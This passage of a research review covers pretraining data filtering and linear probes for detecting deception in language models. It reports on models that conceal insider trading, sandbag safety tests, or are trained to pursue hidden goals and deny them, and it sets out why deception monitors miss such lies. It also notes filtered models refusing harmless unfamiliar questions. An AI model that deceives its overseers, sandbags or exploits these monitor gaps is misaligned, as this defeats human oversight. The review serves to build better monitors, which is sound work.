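If a model learns a fact only when it appears above some threshold rate, a filter doesn't have to catch every document containing that fact. Scaling Gu and colleagues' biography results to 6.9 billion parameters gives a threshold of about 0.1 appearances per billion tokens, or 55 in this training run. A model might therefore learn little about a fact that still appears 20 times after filtering. But the threshold falls as models grow, so a filter good enough for one model could miss too many documents for a larger one. A model may also infer a scientific fact from related ones.

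Anthropic has also tested filtering, with a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. Scores on general knowledge, prose and code did not fall significantly.

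The researchers' most accurate classifier needed too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so they used it to double-check documents that a less demanding one had flagged. The resulting filter slightly raised the hazard score instead of lowering it. They had evaluated the classifiers on artificial documents, which may differ too much from real web text.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that leading developers increasingly filter pretraining data, but what they filter out varies. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes filtering out sexual content and sensitive personal information, and defers detection tailored to individual harms to future models.

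### Recognizing a subject the model never learned

A model that lacks dangerous knowledge may still need to recognize requests for it, because users can supply the missing information. The models O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data answered specialist questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding a safeguard after training lowered their performance, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

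*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested whether models trained on filtered data can recognize the content that was filtered out. The study used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous topics and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Besides removing whole documents, it filtered individual tokens in two ways. With loss masking, the model reads medical tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

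To label the tokens, they found 600 dictionary entries about medicine in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these entries, or weakly activated one and was next to a medical token. They then used these labels to train a classifier that takes much less compute to run, and applied it to the whole corpus.

With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. For document filtering, the factor was about 30. Both factors grew with model size. This is compatible with a threshold that falls as models grow, because the factors compare each filtered model with unfiltered ones and can rise even if larger filtered models also learn more from the text the filters miss.

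Linear probes distinguished medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, and the gap shrank as the models grew. Rathi and Radford also trained chat versions of the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained with document filtering refused other questions almost as often as medical ones.

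A model can flag a subject it has hardly learned. Rathi and Radford think it does so by separating tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. For example, if a filter replaces every occurrence of a drug's name in the training data, the vector for that token stays close to random. A probe can then learn that such vectors usually indicate medicine, even if the model has no concept of medicine.

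The researchers checked this by training probes to distinguish text on neurology from text on infectious disease. Probes on the filtered models did much worse than those on the unfiltered one. The filtered models apparently represented medicine as unfamiliar without clearly separating its branches. A developer who filtered two hazards out of the training data might therefore be unable to make the model treat them differently.

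Unfamiliarity could also be an unreliable warning sign. The ordinary questions came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, and most were probably about familiar subjects. A model that refuses whatever looks strange might also refuse a harmless question about an obscure craft. It might miss a medical request written in everyday words, since the tokens would all be familiar. Many toxic remarks also contain only common words, and to recognize them a model needs examples of how people use those words to demean others.

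Developers can use a separate classifier, trained on dangerous text, to recognize hazards so that the main model doesn't have to. Chen and colleagues' filter used a small classifier of this kind, which had an F1 score of 0.94 out of 1 on their artificial documents (F1 penalizes both missed documents and false alarms). But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the classifier, so keeping dangerous knowledge out of the main model matters most for open-weight models.

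### Confining or suppressing knowledge

Filtering training data produces a model with fixed gaps in its knowledge, so a developer who wanted a second version for vetted virologists would have to train it separately. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative called GRAM, developed with AE Studio. GRAM adds neurons to every layer and assigns a group of them to each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology text, the general weights stay frozen and only the virology group changes. Deleting that group afterwards removes most of what the model learned from that text.

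With four subjects, a single training run yields 16 possible versions of the model. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a group worked about as well as filtering the related text out of the training data. The knowledge can be separated because training puts it in a known place, so nobody has to find a clean direction for it later. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not how well they do practical tasks, and Anthropic hasn't used the method in any Claude model. The company also warns that some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate.

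Methods that confine knowledge to one part of a network may tolerate labelling mistakes better than filtering does. *Beyond Data Filtering* cites tests in which one such method still worked when developers had identified only half of the harmful examples, while filtering fails in that case. Once the labelled examples have established a place in the network for a subject, some of what the model learns from unlabelled examples may be stored there too.

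Another approach exposes the model to the unwanted text but reverses the training signal. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal training on filtered text with steps that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At one billion parameters, restoring the lost ability took over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as it did with filtering alone. This model had seen more medical text than the filtered one but was harder to retrain, so the number of exposures matters less than what the model learns from each.

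When O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately wrong biology to the last stage of training, their filtered models often scored higher on the hazard test. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better on multiple-choice questions.

### Text about AI misbehaviour

Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could also filter out research describing how AI systems might deceive people or sabotage their work. Whether this would help depends on whether such text mainly teaches a model to recognize misbehaviour or to expect it of itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of text about AI in the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models.

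Their filter removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of documents. For other models, they kept the web text and added synthetic articles, stories and papers in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and behaved either badly or well. When spread over all of training, the synthetic documents made up about 1% of the text. Other versions got a tenth as much synthetic text, added only near the end of training.

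The test described situations, such as designing a successor model, and offered one acceptable and one misaligned action in each. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned one, before and after the usual training to be a helpful assistant.

| Text about AI | Base model | After assistant training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Most AI text removed | 30.9% | 30.8% |
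| Bad behaviour added throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Bad behaviour added in last 9% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| Bad behaviour added in last 1% | 73.5% | 45.7% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Good behaviour added in last 9% | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Good behaviour added in last 1% | 0.9% | 15.2% |

The base models tended to imitate their training data, as the unsteered models did in the 4chan experiment. After assistant training, the model whose pretraining data included text about bad behaviour throughout made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues think this may be the effect Li and colleagues described, in which early exposure to a behaviour makes it easier to train away. But when the same kind of text came only near the end of pretraining, the finished models were worse than those trained on ordinary web text.

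More exposure therefore didn't have a consistent effect. The model given text about bad behaviour throughout training was trained on about 11 times as much of it as the two versions given it only late, yet it chose misaligned actions less often both before and after assistant training. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation. Perhaps a model that was trained on such documents early already predicts them well, so later ones change it less. The results for base models given text about good behaviour also fit this explanation, since early exposure made the late documents slightly less effective.

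Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The documents about good behaviour often describe an AI that considers a misaligned action and rejects it. Like the rewritten passages in Maini and colleagues' experiment, they increase the model's exposure to a harmful concept without presenting it as normal. Adding good examples also lowered the rate on questions based on textbooks, for which the researchers had generated no documents. In base models it fell from 39.6% to 5.9%, while adding bad behaviour throughout made little difference (40.1%).

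Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, and choosing between two written options is very different from misbehaving in a real task. Their data also can't show whether the number of synthetic tokens or their share of the training text matters. The two late versions were trained on the same 500 million synthetic tokens, which made up 1% of the text in one case and half of it in the other. The higher share had a somewhat larger effect on base models, but it also came later in training.

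*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) trained image generators on sets of 100,000 to 8 million images, of which 0% to 9.6% were unsafe. With a fixed training budget, how often the models produced unsafe images depended on the share of unsafe images in the training set, not their absolute number. Filtering out a given fraction worked equally well with one million images and with eight million.

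These results measure what models produce, which may not reflect how well they represent a concept. Tice and colleagues didn't probe their models for a representation of misbehaviour, but they have released the models. Researchers could therefore check whether the model trained on text about misbehaviour throughout has a cleaner direction for it than the one trained on filtered data, and whether steering along that direction works better.

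## Is deception a rare concept, and how cleanly is it represented

Researchers have looked for deception inside language models mostly with linear probes. These probes are often almost perfect at detecting the kind of lie they were trained on, but they miss other kinds. If deception is rare in the language models' training text, the models may never have formed a clean representation of it, which would explain the failures.

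### Words, stories and lies to a user

Words for lying ("lie", "fraud", "bluff") are common in training text, and so are descriptions of people deceiving each other, as in novels, court reports and news stories. But a safety monitor has to detect a model deceiving the user it is talking to, and examples of that are rare.

This ranking is based on a judgment about ordinary text rather than on corpus counts. Counting words for deception would be easy, except that "lie" has other meanings, as in "lie down". Counting descriptions of deception would require a classifier that processes whole passages. A model's own lies are the hardest to count because a transcript in which a model lies can be identical to one in which it tells the truth.

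Natural examples of deception are scarce, even when researchers look for them. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, cite several recent incidents in which AI agents tried to mislead people, but the researchers had to use games, instructions and pressure to collect lies because models rarely deceive spontaneously. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that nobody has examples of the case that matters most, a highly capable model lying strategically about its goals. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, used social pressure to try to get a small Qwen model to answer 27 questions wrongly when it could answer them correctly, and succeeded once.

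This scarcity may not matter if a model uses the same features for its own lies as for other people's. Recognizing that a character in a novel is lying helps predict what happens when the truth comes out, so stories should teach a model a good deal about deception. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) starts from the idea that a language model infers what sort of speaker would produce a text and then writes as that speaker. On this view, a model that lies to its user is writing as a kind of character that appears often in its training text. If it needs a separate feature for its own lies, it has had very little text to learn that feature from.

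### The probe from 2025

Much of the recent work builds on a probe from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, by Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025). They gave a model simple factual statements as if it had written them, once after telling it to pretend to be honest and once after telling it to pretend to be deceptive. They left out the end of each statement, so the activations came from before it turned out to be true or false. The probe learned to tell the two instructions apart. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, explain that this forces the probe to rely on the model's intention instead of the statement's content.

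The test settings were quite different from the training data. In one, a model concealed insider trading, and in another it deliberately did badly on safety tests. Researchers usually evaluate such probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest answers as more deceptive than lies. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the probe's AUROC was above 0.96 in settings such as these two.

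A monitor also needs a threshold for raising an alarm. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary honest answers, the probe detected 96% of the lies in a role-playing test. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found that the released code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across all answers, even though the probe classifies each answer by its average token score. Recalculating the threshold from these averages lowered detection to 73.2%.

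Some false alarms had an obvious pattern, such as the many harmless pieces of fiction that the probe flagged. In another case, the model was told to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, then was asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe classified the answer as deceptive. A probe that Natarajan and colleagues had trained with instructions about outright lies classified it correctly.

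### Other kinds of lies

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) built Liars' Bench to test how well lie detectors generalize. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes of the 2025 type performed close to chance on most of these datasets with the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary answers.

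In the hardest dataset, which involves hazardous questions, the model is asked whether it knows an answer and says no, though it has shown that it does. On Llama-3.3-70B, the benchmark's probe had an AUROC of 0.12, meaning it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, got 0.14 on a Mistral model, while a probe trained on half of this dataset scored 0.94 on the other half. This probe also had the advantage of reading the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether the answer had been deceptive.

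The Llama probe read layer 20 of 80. When Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe the same way on the middle layer, its AUROC on the hazardous questions was 0.936, but it still detected none of the 139 lies at the 1% threshold. The lies scored higher than honest answers to similar questions but below the threshold, which was based on ordinary answers on other subjects.

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) asked whether a probe fails on new kinds of lies because the information is missing or because the probe uses the wrong direction. They trained a probe for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on role-playing lies, then found the 100 directions along which the model's activations on those lies varied most. These directions did contain the information, since probes that used only them and were trained directly on the new kinds of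 lies scored 0.936 and 0.950 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.869 on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests.

They then looked for components that would help a probe trained only on role-playing lies. In one version, they used labels from the new dataset to help choose the components. In another, a language model read descriptions of the components and picked those that seemed likely to generalize.

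| What the role-playing probe could use | AUROC, insider-trading report | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| The full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components picked from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| About 15 components picked with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The components the original probe relied on most did not transfer any better than the full activation. They seemed to track features of the role-playing scenarios, while the useful components represented the contrast between honesty and deception more abstractly.

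### Characters who lie

Mahadik and Skapars tried to avoid such features by not training on a dataset of lies. They had models answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction for deception. The characters also differed along a few main directions, and probes limited to the first three of these usually transferred better between datasets. The models had 3 and 8 billion parameters.

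Al Zami and colleagues repeated this with Llama-3.3-70B. Ordinary probes trained on a single dataset averaged 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on others. The direction from the characters averaged 0.832 without any labelled lies, and 0.916 after the researchers added ten characters who admit, deny or lack knowledge. But adding random characters sometimes helped as much, and on Qwen2.5-72B the extended direction did worse than ordinary probes (0.453 against 0.559).

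Much of the improvement on the hazardous questions came from wording. Nearly all the lies there deny knowledge, while most of the honest answers claim it. Checking only whether an answer is a denial, without looking inside the model, gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore kept only the answers that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were true. On these answers, the extended direction scored 0.721, within the range of scores from random directions (up to 0.733).

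They also built a direction for whether the model knows the answer. They took 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, followed each with the same scripted denial, and used the difference in activations as the direction. It scored 0.793 on the identical denials in Llama and 0.840 in Mistral, clearly above random directions in both. It beat random directions only slightly in Qwen and not at all in Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. The Llama and Mistral results aren't conclusive either, because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so the direction may partly track subject matter.

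### More examples, and models trained to lie

Hollinsworth and colleagues collected far more training examples than earlier studies did. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain a lie that a reader can identify from the text. In a typical case, an assistant gives a false answer and then insists it was accurate.

Probes trained on FIBS were tested on lies that no reader could identify. Eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B had been trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, and the probes had to distinguish false denials of that goal from true denials of other goals. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last, which may not have believed that it had the goal. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was a lie from one and true from the other, and the probe separated them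 with an AUROC of 0.995.

After each denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe, so these results don't show that a probe is necessary.

Cooney and colleagues had found that probes transferred much worse to models trained to lie. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. For the 2025 type of probe, the median fell from 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt to 0.52 on lies learned in training. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the threshold was again part of the problem.

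Some errors may come from the test data. Cooney and colleagues had another model review a related set of hazardous questions in Liars' Bench, and it disagreed with the answer marked correct in 34% of the cases labelled as lies. A model that gives a different answer in such a case may be right.

### Twelve facts and a perfect score

*Rift* illustrates how a probe can score perfectly without necessarily detecting lies. Nyoma collected true and false answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B about twelve facts each in geography, science and history. Probes trained on any one subject scored 1.000 on the other two.

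The prompts invited the model to play a fiction game to get lies and asked a short, direct question to get the truth. A probe that only recognized the game would also score 1.000, and switching from capitals to chemistry wouldn't reveal the mistake. Nyoma acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template. The training sets were also tiny. Some linear probe can nearly always separate 24 activations of about 1,500 numbers each, however they are labelled. The transfer test is therefore the only meaningful evidence, but it can't rule out template recognition because every subject used the same template.

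Nyoma then replaced the fiction game with a bluffing game and compared activations across model families by their similarity to a fixed set of reference prompts. The average AUROC was 0.873 when only the game changed and 0.821 when the model family changed too. Both scores are far above chance, so the probes had learned something beyond one template. But differences in prompt length may have raised the scores. After Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the length of the others, transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, although the padding may have disrupted Phi-3.

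Steering also looked successful at first because of a loose criterion. Adding the probe's direction made the model give nonsense answers about all eight facts, such as "Snowfall" for Everest, and each counted as a lie because it lacked the correct word. When Nyoma required a plausible false answer, the count was zero out of eight.

A simple control would be to use the fiction game for both kinds of answer, by writing some versions of the game that require the truth. A probe that detects only the template would then do no better than chance.

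### Why transfer fails

Probes do well on the kind of lie they were trained on, which suggests that models have had enough exposure to deception to represent it. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each test dataset, the probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Yoo and Skapars' results also show that the information was present when transfer failed.

High scores on familiar lies are weaker evidence than they seem, because those probes can also use wording and templates. The identical denials are a better test, and scores on them were lower. Some evidence also fits an effect of exposure. Across 31 models, Cooney and colleagues found that detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71, as expected if larger models can learn rarer concepts. But more capable models also differ in many other ways. A direct test would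 vary the amount of deceptive text in training and probe the resulting models.

Another explanation is that deception is several concepts, in which case even a perfect probe for one kind of lie would miss others. Natarajan and colleagues trained probes with instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment, and tested them on ten datasets. The standard probe averaged 0.689 and the best single probe 0.721. Choosing the best type for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797. On artificial data where they knew the type in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 types.

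The scores of the 16 probes fell into four groups, and those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery were almost interchangeable. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, conclude that a general direction for truth exists alongside directions for particular domains. The general direction is good for detection, but the narrower ones work better for steering. The researchers also found that training after pretraining makes sycophantic lying (telling users what they want to hear) more distinct from other kinds. The frequency of deception in pretraining web text therefore can't fully explain the differences between kinds of lying.

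Or the examples used to train probes may be unrepresentative. In that case, better examples should improve transfer even if the model stays the same, and several experiments found this:

- In 2,000 probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance. The choice of facts explained 2.5%.
- Al Zami and colleagues raised average AUROC from 0.778 to 0.878 by training a probe on Llama's own lies instead of pairs of instructions.
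- On an unfamiliar test, Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes were still improving when the training set reached 153,000 transcripts.

More varied training data doesn't always improve a probe. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and the mixture of all three was never the best training set. When Cooney and colleagues used the more varied instructions from Natarajan and colleagues, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. A few types of lie in similar formats may not provide enough variety, whereas FIBS also varies the source, length and structure of the conversation.

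The evidence suggests that the main cause is unrepresentative examples, and that real differences between kinds of deception make the problem worse. Rarity probably matters more for the probe than for the model. Because models seldom lie on their own, researchers have to produce lies artificially, and probes learn to recognize the artificial setting. Too little exposure could still be a cause for strategic lies that come from a model's own goals, because there are no good examples to test this on.

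### Checks for a monitor

Anyone building a monitor for a rare concept should count independent examples, not just rows of data. A thousand lies from one template may train a probe less well than a hundred lies from different situations. Test sets also need enough lies to measure the detection rate precisely. With only 34, as in the Gemma test, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points.

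A detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms when lies are rare. With thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors that Al Zami and colleagues compared caught more than 47% of the lies on any model. Suppose a monitor catches 47% of lies at that false alarm rate, and one answer in 10,000 is a lie. In a million answers, it would catch 47 of 100 lies and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 214 would point to a lie. Such a monitor could still help decide which answers a more expensive system should examine.

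To test whether a deception probe depends on wording, its builder can use lies and honest answers with identical text, along with true answers given in role-play and fiction. The builder should also test random directions, since some will score well on a small dataset by chance. If the lies come from a model trained to lie, the probe should also be run on the activations of the model before that training, as it processes the same transcripts. If the probe works equally well there, it is probably detecting something in the text.

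Evaluating a deception probe in another language requires examples and thresholds for that language, because both the direction and the normal range of scores can change, as they did for the assistant direction. Natarajan et al. and Al Zami et al. used only English. Nyoma's probe, trained on English lies, scored 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, but every question was about a capital city.

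Finally, the builder can train a probe for a frequent concept, such as sentiment, with the same method and number of examples, and test it on equally unfamiliar text. If that probe also fails, the method or the examples are probably at fault. If it succeeds where the deception probe fails, the cause could be either that deception is rare or that many different things count as deception. A third probe, for a rare but well-defined concept such as an obscure craft, would help separate these two causes.
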